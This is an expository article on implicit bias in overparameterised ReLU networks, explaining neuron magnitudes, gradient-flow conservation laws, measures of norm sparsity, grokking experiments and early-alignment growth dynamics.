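# Why gradient descent leaves most neurons small in overparameterised ReLU networks

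## What is a neuron's norm, and when is a trained network sparse?

A neural network is a function with many numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit the examples. After training, a few of the network's units, called neurons, can have large weights while most of the others have weights near zero, even when the training objective doesn't penalise large weights. Researchers have several partial explanations, but these are hard to compare because papers use "small", "unused" and "sparse" to mean different things.

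Most of the theory concerns the two-layer network with rectified linear units, or ReLUs:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is the input and m is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron j takes a weighted sum of the inputs using its incoming weights w_j, adds a bias b_j, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an outgoing weight a_j. If the input is a single number, each neuron's output is a bent line that is zero on one side of the point −b_j/w_j and sloped on the other, and the network sums m of these lines. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, train 100 such neurons on a target that is the sum of four neurons, so 96 are surplus.

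A loss function L measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random minibatch of S examples, which makes each step noisy. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use η/S as the noise level. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. It follows a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. Theorists prefer it because they can apply calculus to it directly.

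In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) call a network overparameterised when it has more parameters than training points. The slightly different condition that matters here is that the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and the training algorithm ends at one of them. The algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though the loss has no penalty that favours them.

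The size of the initial random weights affects which solution training reaches. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses large initial weights to produce the lazy regime, in which each neuron barely moves from its starting value and the network behaves like a linear model. In the feature-learning regime, neurons change substantially in direction and size. As a result, the tangent kernel, a matrix that records how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another, evolves during training instead of staying fixed as it does in the lazy regime (*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, 2019).

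### The size of one neuron

We treat the bias as an extra entry of w_j with a constant input of 1, so the norm ‖w_j‖, which is the vector's Euclidean length, includes the bias.

For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore leaves the function exactly as it was:

(a_j/c) max(0, c w_j·x) = a_j max(0, w_j·x).

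A neuron with ‖w‖ = 10 and a = 0.1 computes the same function as one with ‖w‖ = 0.1 and a = 10 whose w points in the same direction. The first looks a hundred times larger if we compare incoming norms, and a hundred times smaller if we compare outgoing weights. The product |a_j|·‖w_j‖ is 1 for both. This product is the neuron's magnitude, and it doesn't change when w_j is multiplied by a positive constant and a_j is divided by the same constant.

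The neuron's magnitude, |a_j|·‖w_j‖, also limits its effect on the output. Since |a_j max(0, w_j·x)| is at most |a_j|·‖w_j‖·‖x‖, deleting a neuron of magnitude 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01‖x‖, where x includes the bias entry. Neither |a_j| nor ‖w_j‖ alone gives this bound.

Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, describe the rescaling freedom as a valley of equal loss that extends to infinity. In their smallest example, f(x) = uvx, all pairs (u, v) with the same product lie on a hyperbola, and half the squared norm, (u² + v²)/2, reaches its minimum of |uv| where |u| = |v|. Similarly, for a ReLU neuron, (a² + ‖w‖²)/2 is at least |a|·‖w‖, with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. The neuron's magnitude, |a|·‖w‖, is therefore also the smallest half squared norm with which a single neuron can compute the same function.

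*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) and *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) both measure neurons by this product. The condensation overview by Xu and colleagues plots only the incoming norm, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the outgoing norm. Whether the choice of measure matters depends on how training divides a neuron's magnitude between its two layers.

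### What gradient flow conserves

Under gradient flow the division follows a simple law. Let r_i be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output there, and let n be the number of examples. The two gradients for neuron j are

∂L/∂a_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i max(0, w_j·x_i)

∂L/∂w_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i a_j 1[w_j·x_i > 0] x_i

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiply the first by a_j, and take the dot product of the second with w_j. Both give (1/n) Σ_i r_i a_j max(0, w_j·x_i), because switching z off when it is negative is the same as taking max(0, z). Gradient flow changes a_j² at the rate −2a_j ∂L/∂a_j and ‖w_j‖² at the rate −2w_j·∂L/∂w_j. These rates are equal, so

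a_j² − ‖w_j‖² = constant.

The geometry explains why. The loss does not change along the valley of rescalings, so its gradient has no component in that direction.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the law for any differentiable loss and for every hidden neuron of a deep fully connected ReLU network. Marcotte and colleagues add that in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, m hidden neurons give m conserved quantities, and no other independent quantity is conserved for every dataset. So no general conservation law fixes one neuron's magnitude relative to another's.

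Write D for the conserved difference and M for the magnitude. Solving for the two layers gives

a² = D/2 + √(D²/4 + M²) and ‖w‖² = −D/2 + √(D²/4 + M²).

If M grows far beyond |D|, the neuron's incoming norm and the size of its outgoing weight both approach √M, so the neuron is nearly balanced, but if M stays small, the starting imbalance D dominates. For example, if a neuron begins with ‖w‖ = 1 and a = 0.01 and training drives M to zero, its outgoing weight vanishes, but its incoming norm stays almost exactly 1 because D is about −1. The neuron would appear among the large ones in a histogram of incoming norms, although it contributes nothing.

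In one full-batch step of finite size, the cross terms cancel by the identity above and a² − ‖w‖² changes by η² times the difference of the squared gradients, so it drifts slowly when η is small. Minibatch noise has a more systematic effect. Ziyin and colleagues prove that when each side has a single weight, the noise makes the imbalance decay exponentially, at a rate proportional to η/S. With vectors on either side, SGD balances the gradient noise of the two layers, which need not make their norms equal. In the paper's experiment with 200 hidden ReLU neurons, the overall norms of the two layers did end up approximately equal. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, also removes the imbalance. Small initial weights leave little imbalance to remove, so balance is often a reasonable approximation for neurons that have grown, but a poor one for neurons that started large and changed little.

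A balanced neuron of magnitude M has a² = ‖w‖² = M, so the norm of all its parameters together is √(a² + ‖w‖²) = √(2M). Magnitudes of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 become norms of about 1.41, 0.14 and 0.014, so the ratio of largest to smallest falls from ten thousand to a hundred. If the norms have a flat density near zero, the density of the magnitudes grows like 1/√M there, which appears as a tall spike in a histogram. If the magnitudes have a flat density near zero, the density of the norms falls to zero. A histogram of the same weights can therefore show many near-zero neurons or few, depending on whether its horizontal axis is magnitude or norm.

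### Four kinds of sparsity

A network has norm sparsity when a few neurons account for most of the total magnitude and the rest are close to zero. This is the pattern to explain, and it is easy to confuse with three others.

Condensation concerns directions. Xu and colleagues use the word for neurons in one layer that gather into groups with similar outputs, and they measure it by the cosine similarity between weight vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Two ReLU neurons that share a direction act as one:

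a₁ max(0, αw·x) + a₂ max(0, w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂) max(0, w·x), for α > 0.

The identity also lets us split neurons if we read it from right to left. For example, a neuron with a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1 has magnitude 1. We can replace it with 100 neurons in the same direction, each with a = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 0.1. Each copy has magnitude 0.01, and their outputs add up to the original neuron's output for every input. The network still computes a simple function with one bend, but none of its neurons is large.

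The split also does not change the totals, since the magnitudes still sum to 1 and the squared weights still sum to 2. So a preference for small total norm, whether it comes from a penalty or from the algorithm, cannot by itself favour one large neuron over a hundred small copies. It may well favour few directions (the smallest total magnitude that can represent a function is called the variation norm), but a theory that predicts few directions does not necessarily predict few large neurons.

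Condensation can also cause the opposite error, because large neurons can cancel each other. Two neurons with the same input weights and outgoing weights of +5 and −5 are both large, but their combined output is zero.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines activation sparsity as a substantial fraction of zeros among a network's hidden values, in a pattern that depends on the input. This fraction can be very high in language models whose feed-forward layers use the square of a ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of these values are zero on average in Nemotron-H-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share started near 50%, roughly what random weights with symmetric signs would give, and rose quickly to 82% during training. Activation sparsity does not imply small norms. If each neuron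 fires on a different 7% of the inputs, all of them may be large and none dispensable. A network with five large neurons and 95 negligible ones may also have no activation sparsity, because all hundred can fire on every input.

A dead neuron outputs zero on every training input. The indicator in the gradient formula is then zero for every example, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights is zero, and without weight decay they stay where they were when it died. A dead neuron is therefore not necessarily small, since one that is dead from the start keeps its initial magnitude, which may exceed that of many working neurons. With weight decay of strength λ, the analysis by Xu, Lin and colleagues shows that a dead neuron shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t while its direction stays fixed. Deleting a dead neuron cannot alter the fit to the training data,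 but it can alter predictions on new inputs, because some of them may activate the neuron.

### Counting the neurons that matter

The crudest way to turn norm sparsity into a number is a threshold: count the neurons whose magnitude exceeds some cut-off. A second is the participation ratio,

(Σ_j M_j)² / Σ_j M_j²,

where M_j is the magnitude of neuron j. It equals k when k neurons have equal magnitude and the others have none, and it moves smoothly between such cases without a cut-off. The third is pruning: delete neurons, usually from the smallest upwards, until the predictions change by more than some tolerance.

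Take 100 neurons, five of magnitude 1 and 95 of magnitude 0.01. The magnitudes sum to 5.95, and the square of that is about 35.4. The squared magnitudes sum to 5.0095. The participation ratio is therefore about 7.1, a little above the five that stand out, because the 95 small neurons together hold 16% of the total. Here is the same arithmetic for three networks of 100 neurons:

| Network | Above a tenth of the largest | Above a tenth of the mean | Participation ratio | Participation ratio after merging shared directions |
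|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 copies at 0.01, one direction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Five at 1, 95 at 0.01, all directions different | 5 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The two thresholds disagree completely about the last network. A tenth of the mean is about 0.006 there, and every small neuron clears it.

Two papers can correctly report different participation ratios for the same network if they measure neuron size differently. Suppose all the neurons in the last network are balanced. The ratio is about 7 when computed from their magnitudes M, but about 35 when computed from their full parameter norms √(2M) or from one layer's norms, because the small neurons then count as a tenth of the large ones rather than a hundredth.

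Pruning directly tests how much the small neurons affect the network's output, and the result depends on how they combine. Removing all 95 changes the output by at most 0.95 times the length of the input. If they point in nearly the same direction and have the same sign, the change can come close to this bound, which is about the effect of removing one large neuron. If their directions are scattered and their signs are mixed, most of their contributions cancel.

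Sager and colleagues applied all three methods to one layer. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, and measured the outgoing norms of the first hidden layer. They used weight decay and Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the run illustrates the measures but is not evidence about training without a penalty. About 84 neurons had outgoing norms below a tenth of the layer's mean, which leaves 172. The participation ratio was about 154. When they deleted neurons in order of increasing norm, test accuracy stayed above 90% until 62% of the neurons were gone, which leaves about 97. A greedy search for removable neurons left 65.

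The rescaling ambiguity affects outgoing norms, so Sager and colleagues also multiplied each norm by the neuron's average activation, giving a product that rescaling cannot change. This lowered the participation ratio from 60% of the layer to 34%, or about 88 neurons. Much of the apparent width came from neurons with sizeable outgoing weights but low average activation.

None of these counts merges neurons that share a direction, so all of them can miss condensation. The effective width of a network is the number of neurons left after merging those that share a direction and dropping those of negligible magnitude. Pinson applied the merging step to a network of 250 hidden neurons, trained from small initial weights to separate two classes of images. Merging neurons whose full weight vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 (an angle of under three degrees) left 150 neurons and raised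 the loss by only 0.1%. Her rule adds the squared norms of the merged neurons, which for balanced neurons is the same as adding their magnitudes.

Even effective width can exceed the smallest number of neurons needed to compute the same function. Two neurons with opposite directions can compute a linear function, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Two such pairs add up to another linear function, which a single pair could compute. The four neurons can all have different directions, though, so merging would not reduce their number.

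## What do measurements of neuron norms show?

The most detailed record of individual neuron norms comes from *A Tale of Two Circuits*, in which Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network on a small logic problem called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from examples which three matter. This is hard because knowing only one or two of those bits still leaves a 50% chance of guessing the label.

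The network has 1,000 hidden neurons and about 42,000 parameters, for 1,000 training examples. Merrill and colleagues trained it by SGD on minibatches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, and repeated the run with five random seeds. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the correct label and f(x) is the network's output. The loss is zero once the output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

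The network fits the training examples early, while its accuracy on new inputs stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy jumps to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### From a thousand neurons to six or eight

To see which neurons determine the predictions, Merrill and colleagues delete neurons in order of incoming norm, smallest first, and find the smallest number of remaining neurons that still gives the same predicted label as the full network on every input in a chosen set. This number is large while the network is only memorising, and falls by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy rises. The five runs end with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons, which is far sparser than the modular-addition network of Sager and colleagues. The parity test is lenient in that it compares only the signs of the outputs and ignores changes in their size.

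Merrill and colleagues plot the average incoming norm for three groups of neurons: those that end up in the final subnetwork, all the others, and a random group the same size as the final subnetwork. The three averages stay close together until shortly before test accuracy jumps. Then the norms in the final subnetwork grow rapidly while the rest slowly decay. Plots of individual neurons show the norms of most of the 1,000 neurons falling to near zero, so the network has norm sparsity as measured by incoming norm.

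The same plots show that, in this task, the neurons that are largest early in training don't stay largest. When training accuracy first passes 98%, the neurons that will eventually be largest are still inactive. The ones that are largest at that point grow a little more and then decay towards zero.

Incoming norm is a reasonable measure of neuron size late in these runs, because by then weight decay has removed most of the imbalance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. It is less reliable early in training.

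### Why so few neurons can compute parity

Three bits have eight possible combinations. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 when all three bits are +1 and 0 otherwise, since any other combination has a sum of at most 1. Changing the signs of the input weights gives a detector for any other combination. Eight detectors compute the label exactly if the outgoing weights are +1 for combinations whose product is +1 and −1 for the rest. The same method needs 2^k neurons for k relevant bits.

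Merrill and colleagues also construct a version with six neurons. Four detect the four combinations with a positive label and have outgoing weights of +10. The other two have outgoing weights of −1 and fire on wider sets of inputs. For example, one fires whenever x₃ = +1 and the other two bits are not both +1. That covers two combinations with a negative label and one with a positive label, but in the positive case a detector with weight +10 outweighs it.

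The trained subnetworks match these two constructions in size, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that training finds variants of the constructions. This remains a guess about how the networks work, because the match is only in the number of neurons.

Four neurons would be enough. With X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the function

1 + 2 max(0, X − 1) − max(0, X + 1) − max(0, −X − 1)

equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 when X is −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is the correct label each time. The constant 1 comes from a neuron with a bias of 1 and no input weights. None of the five runs found a network this small.

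Weight decay gives no particular reason to expect a network with few neurons, because it penalises the size of the weights and not the number of neurons. Counting biases, the magnitudes in the four-neuron network are 1, 4, 2 and 2, which sum to 9. If the eight detectors have a bias of −1 instead of −2 and outgoing weights of ±½, each still outputs zero on the wrong combinations. Each then has magnitude ½ × 2 = 1, so the total is 8. Both networks have zero hinge loss, but once their neurons are balanced, the eight-neuron network has the slightly smaller penalty.

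### What the penalty does in the parity runs

Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss of neurons directly to weight decay, which dominates training once the hinge loss is close to zero. A rough calculation supports this. In the usual implementation, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, in addition to the change from the loss gradient. An epoch (one pass through the training set) takes 32 steps.

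Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated the parity setup 20 times with the same learning rate and weight decay. On average, the network without Leon's added mechanisms reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 70 and perfect test accuracy at epoch 137, after about 4,400 steps. Over that many steps, a weight with no gradient from the loss shrinks to about 1.2% of its starting value. Weight decay alone is therefore strong enough to make unused neurons small in the time grokking takes.

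Merrill and colleagues repeated their experiment with weight decay of 0.001, and separately with four relevant bits, and found the same pattern both times. The result with the weaker penalty shows that the pattern does not depend on one finely chosen setting. It doesn't isolate an implicit effect, however, because weights that receive no gradient still shrink towards zero, though ten times more slowly. Isolating one would require a run with no weight decay, which they do not report.

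Leon also counted dead neurons, meaning those whose average activity over the training and test inputs was essentially zero. Almost no neurons were dead in the fifteen configurations that generalised most slowly, which include the plain network. If the norms in these runs behaved as they did in the original experiment, nearly all of the small neurons were still firing.

In the fifteen fastest configurations, by contrast, about 71% of neurons were dead. All fifteen added a mechanism that adjusts each neuron's firing threshold to keep its activity near a target, and another that removes weak connections. About seven neurons were enough to reproduce the fastest configuration's predictions. The number of dead neurons can therefore vary widely between networks that contain a small working subnetwork.

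### Inactive neurons in other grokking experiments

Later grokking studies mostly track whether neurons fire, or the total norm of all the weights, and not the norm of each neuron. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden ReLU neurons on addition modulo 53. They used AdamW, a form of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, with a decay of 1. The share of inactive neurons fell quickly during memorisation and then rose as training continued. With stronger weight decay the turning point came sooner, and so did generalisation. (The paper's abstract and conclusion describe inactivity as decreasing during generalisation, which fits poorly with its own detailed results.)

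The most relevant comparison between training with and without weight decay is in *Grokking in the Ising Model* (Hutchison and Yevick, 2025). In the Ising model, a model from physics, each site of a grid holds a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy depends on how many neighbouring spins agree. Hutchison and Yevick trained networks to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy bands, using 4,000 examples. The networks had four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons without biases. Each training step used all the examples, so there was no minibatch noise. The main runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and initial weights seven times larger than the software's default.

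In these runs many neurons went inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, when the network grokked. Hutchison and Yevick also counted the weights between hidden layers that were smaller than 0.01. The share of such weights rose during the same period, most in the deepest layers, and changed little afterwards. Results were similar when they replaced the ReLU with tanh, which does not output a constant zero for negative inputs. This suggests that the shrinkage does not depend on ReLU neurons dying.

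For comparison, Hutchison and Yevick show a network trained for 25,000 epochs without weight decay, which stayed dense and did not grok. But this network also started from the default initial weights, so two settings changed at once, and they link the sparsity to the combination. Their evidence on accuracy is less confounded. When they varied the decay, test accuracy reached about 83% with it and stayed near 55% without it. They do not report how many weights were small with large initial weights and no decay, which would show what the decay adds.

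Grokking does not require weight decay. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a ReLU network with layers of 200 neurons on a small part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without weight decay, test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million, while the total weight norm increased. By ten million steps test accuracy had collapsed, although training accuracy was still perfect. Activation sparsity, which they also measured, tracked the two phases before the collapse but did not reveal the collapse. They do not report how the growing norm was divided among neurons, so the growth may have come from a few neurons or from all of them.

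The results of two other recent studies also concern only the total weight norm, so they aren't evidence for or against norm sparsity. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for one task size, the total norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) similarly finds a root-mean-square weight of about 0.022 at grokking across five networks of width 512.

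### Does a wider network use more neurons?

If a task needs only a handful of neurons, doubling the network's width might only add spare ones. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) tested this by varying network width from a quarter to four times a standard size. They deleted randomly chosen units (neurons, or single positions in the output of convolutional filters) and estimated what fraction they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. They call the units in that fraction prunable. They also counted redundant units, whose activity is close to a linear combination of other units' activity in the same layer.

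In nearly every experiment, the number of prunable units more than doubled when the width doubled. The exception was a residual network trained on random labels. The trend does not depend on an explicit penalty, since it also appeared, though more weakly, in small networks with a single hidden layer and no explicit regularisation. In image classifiers, adding weight decay, dropout or data augmentation changed the trend only modestly. The number of units that were not prunable also grew when the width doubled, but it less than doubled.

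Random deletion is a poor way to detect norm sparsity because it ignores which neurons are large. Suppose a network needs only five of its neurons. If we delete a random tenth of them all, the five remain with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 59%, whether the network has 100 neurons or 10,000. The fraction of neurons we can safely delete at random is therefore the same at every width, and the number doubles when the width does. Casper and colleagues expect the same doubling in an untrained network, so their method could not distinguish a network with a small fixed core from one that had learned nothing.

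Growth faster than doubling means that wider networks can lose a larger fraction of their units. We would expect this if many units make similar contributions to the output. Deleting half of them would roughly halve the output but rarely change the predicted label, and the random error gets smaller as the number of units grows. The result may therefore reflect contributions being spread across many units as much as units shrinking. Casper and colleagues list several reasons why a unit might be prunable, including small outgoing weights, rare activation and later layers that discard its output. They also find that changing the initial weights can increase the number of prunable units while reducing the number of redundant ones, or the reverse.

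Deleting the smallest parts first is a better test. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues) does this with individual weights in networks trained without weight decay. The researchers repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of weights in each layer, without retraining, until validation accuracy had dropped by 5%. Their fully connected networks, trained with SGD to classify MNIST digits, had two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 ReLU neurons at standard width. The table gives the average share of weights left at each width, and the share we would expect if the number of necessary weights stayed at its standard-width value.

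| Width | Weights before pruning | Share left | Share expected with a fixed core | Approximate number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | 64,000 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | 622,000 |

The number of weights left after pruning grows about 37-fold as the network grows 81-fold. The widest network has more weights after pruning than the 2× network has before it. In residual networks, the share of weights left hardly changes with width, staying between 53% and 55%. This is strong evidence against a fixed core of weights in these networks.

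Weight pruning is weaker evidence about neurons, because a network that keeps a third of its weights might have lost two thirds of its neurons or kept every neuron with a third of its connections. Being able to remove half of the weights is also no sign that training made them small. Schoots and colleagues drew the initial weights uniformly from an interval around zero, and in such a distribution the smallest half of the weights holds only one eighth of the total squared norm before training starts.

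Schoots and colleagues also stopped training the fully connected networks at a loss of 0.2, but the parity networks kept changing long after they had fitted the data. Longer training might have left fewer important weights. Either way, the two results are compatible, because Merrill and colleagues used a single width and a task that eight neurons can solve exactly, and no such solution is known for digit recognition.

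Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, give a condition under which the share of the network that is needed should keep falling as the network grows. Suppose its weights behave increasingly like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are common enough to make the variance infinite. A small fraction of the weights then accounts for most of the total norm. The paper proves that pruning the network to any fixed fraction of its weights, however small, gives a relative error that goes to zero as width increases. The theorem also covers removing whole neurons.

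Their proof assumes that trained networks approach this limit. They expect heavy tails when the learning rate is large relative to the batch size. Casper and colleagues found that learning rate and batch size made no visible difference to their trends, but they multiplied both by the same factor. This kept the ratio constant, so the experiment did not test the prediction.

### Neuron norms without weight decay

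Very few papers publish the distribution of neuron norms from runs without weight decay. Several experiments that look suitable actually use it. For example, *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) trains 1,000 neurons from tiny initial weights on nine data points, but with weight decay of 0.01. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, by Xu and colleagues, starts from large initial weights and deliberately studies weight decay.

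*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) plots weight norms during training on labels that are pure noise. The weights of a hidden layer decay to zero if the network has no biases. Adding biases prevents this decay, but the neurons become inactive on every input, which shows that neurons can be inactive even when their weights have not vanished. Because the labels contain nothing to learn, there is no reason to expect a few neurons to have larger norms than the rest.

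Pinson tracked individual neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and the results bear on why some neurons grow faster than others. The pruning and grokking studies described above could have added evidence of this kind, since Schoots and colleagues and Prakash and Martin both trained networks without weight decay. They report pruned weights, total norms and activity, but no histogram of |a_j|·‖w_j‖. So far, the clearest pictures of a few large neurons among many tiny ones come from training with an explicit penalty.

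## Why do a few neurons outgrow the rest?

Without a penalty in the loss, no general force shrinks the neurons a network doesn't need. A few neurons can still become much larger than the rest if they grow faster. Small initial weights make this possible because neurons then grow exponentially early in training and stop growing once the network fits the data. How much the final sizes differ depends on the data and the initial weights, and in some cases all the neurons end up about the same size.

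### Early alignment

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described this phase in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on the five points (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). With large initial weights, the network fitted the points with an irregular curve. As they scaled all the initial weights down, the curve became simpler, and at a tenth of the original size or less it consisted of straight pieces. During training, the loss stayed almost constant while the bends of the individual neurons moved and lined up with each other, and it fell only afterwards.

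The reason is that small weights make the output very small. Each neuron's contribution is a product of weights from two layers, so multiplying every weight by 0.01 divides the output by 10,000. With a squared-error loss, the derivative r_i is the output minus the target y_i. It therefore starts very close to −y_i and stays there until some neuron has grown a great deal. Until then the neurons have almost no effect on each other, and each follows its own equations:

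da_j/dt = w_j·g_j and dw_j/dt = a_j g_j

where g_j = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, summed over the examples on which neuron j fires.

The second equation shows that a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards g_j, while one with a negative outgoing weight turns towards −g_j. The vector g_j stays constant unless the neuron starts or stops firing on some examples as it turns.

How a neuron turns depends on the sum of y_i max(0, w·x_i) over the training set, where w is its incoming weight vector scaled to length one. The neuron turns to increase this sum if its outgoing weight is positive and to decrease it if the weight is negative. Maennel and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small initial weights, almost every neuron either settles close to a local maximum or minimum of the sum or outputs zero on every training example. These maxima and minima depend only on the data, so widening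 the network does not add directions for neurons to settle in.

The 2018 argument takes the limit as the initial weights go to zero. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) point out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that this argument doesn't bound how long neurons take to turn. The neurons have to finish turning while the network's output is near zero, and that phase lasts only for a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the initial weights.

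Min and colleagues prove such a limit for two-class data in which examples point in broadly similar directions if they share a label and broadly opposite directions if they don't. Each neuron ends up firing either on nothing or on all the examples whose label has the same sign as its outgoing weight, and no others. The time this takes grows like (log n)/√μ, where μ measures how well separated the classes are.

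The proof requires extremely small initial weights, with scale ε at most of order e^(−(n/√μ) log n)/√m. For n = 10 examples and μ = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is 10⁻²⁰. This bound is probably much stricter than necessary, since the paper's experiments with small Gaussian weights on MNIST digits agree with the theory.

Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, prove a similar early split for two classes separated by a small angle. The neurons that stay active gather in two directions, and the rest become permanently inactive. For networks with more than two layers, *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview of sparse recovery and its links to deep learning, describes the theory as still widely open.

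Early alignment produces condensation, but it doesn't by itself make any neuron larger than the others in its group.

### How fast a neuron grows

Suppose a neuron is balanced, so that |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, and let φ_j be the angle between w_j and the direction it is turning towards. The two equations above then become

dφ_j/dt = −‖g_j‖ sin φ_j

dM_j/dt = 2‖g_j‖ cos φ_j · M_j.

The neuron's magnitude M_j grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of its angle to the target direction. A neuron at 90° turns quickly but doesn't grow, and a fully aligned neuron grows at the maximum rate of 2‖g_j‖. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so the neuron shrinks until it turns to within 90°. It can't shrink to zero while g_j is constant, because the part of w_j perpendicular to g_j doesn't change.

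Suppose two neurons have the same initial magnitude and the same g, but one has a cosine of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Let the full rate times the elapsed time equal 10. If the cosines stayed fixed, the first neuron would grow by a factor of e⁹, about 8,100, and the second by e⁶, about 400. The first would then be about 20 times as large as the second.

The cosines do not stay fixed, though, because neurons turn while they grow. In the time a perfectly aligned neuron takes to grow about sevenfold, the cosine of the second neuron rises from 0.6 to 0.93. After that, both grow at almost the same rate. Maennel and colleagues solve the equations exactly for a neuron that keeps firing on the same examples. Once growth is well under way, their solution gives

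M_j ≈ ¼ (|a_j(0)| + ‖w_j(0)‖ cos φ_j(0))² e^(2‖g_j‖t).

The magnitudes of the two balanced neurons differ by a factor of (1.9/1.6)², or about 1.4, instead of 20. A better starting angle therefore gives a balanced neuron only a modest lead over others with the same g.

Differences in the length of g_j matter much more, because they remain in the exponent. Suppose two groups of neurons start with magnitudes of one millionth, and g_j is twice as long for the first group as for the second. By the time the first group reaches a magnitude of 1, the second has reached only 0.001. If both groups start at 0.01 instead, the second reaches 0.1. Smaller initial weights produce larger gaps because the faster group has longer to pull ahead before the network fits the data.

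The length of g_j depends on how many examples the neuron fires on, how large those examples are, and whether their targets reinforce or cancel each other. Pinson shows this on a small artificial dataset with four clusters of points, each at a different distance from the origin. The neurons align at four different speeds, and the loss falls in four separate drops.

### How large neurons stop the others

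Exponential growth continues only while the error is large. The simplest case is a group of neurons that all point in the same direction and together have to reach a total magnitude of β. Let P be their current total. The remaining error, and with it the length of g, is proportional to 1 − P/β, so

dM_j/dt = 2‖g(0)‖ (1 − P/β) M_j.

This is logistic growth. When the group has reached half its target, every neuron in it grows at half the original rate, and when the group has reached 99%, every neuron grows at a hundredth of the original rate. The largest neurons therefore slow the whole group's growth as they grow.

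The shrinking error slows all aligned neurons by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. A neuron stays small only if it is behind before the error disappears. This happens to the slower of the two groups above if the faster group also fits the examples that drive the slower one. The slower neurons then stop at 0.001 while the faster ones are at 1. If the two groups fire on different examples, some error remains for the slower group, which keeps growing until it has reduced that error. This adds later stages to training.

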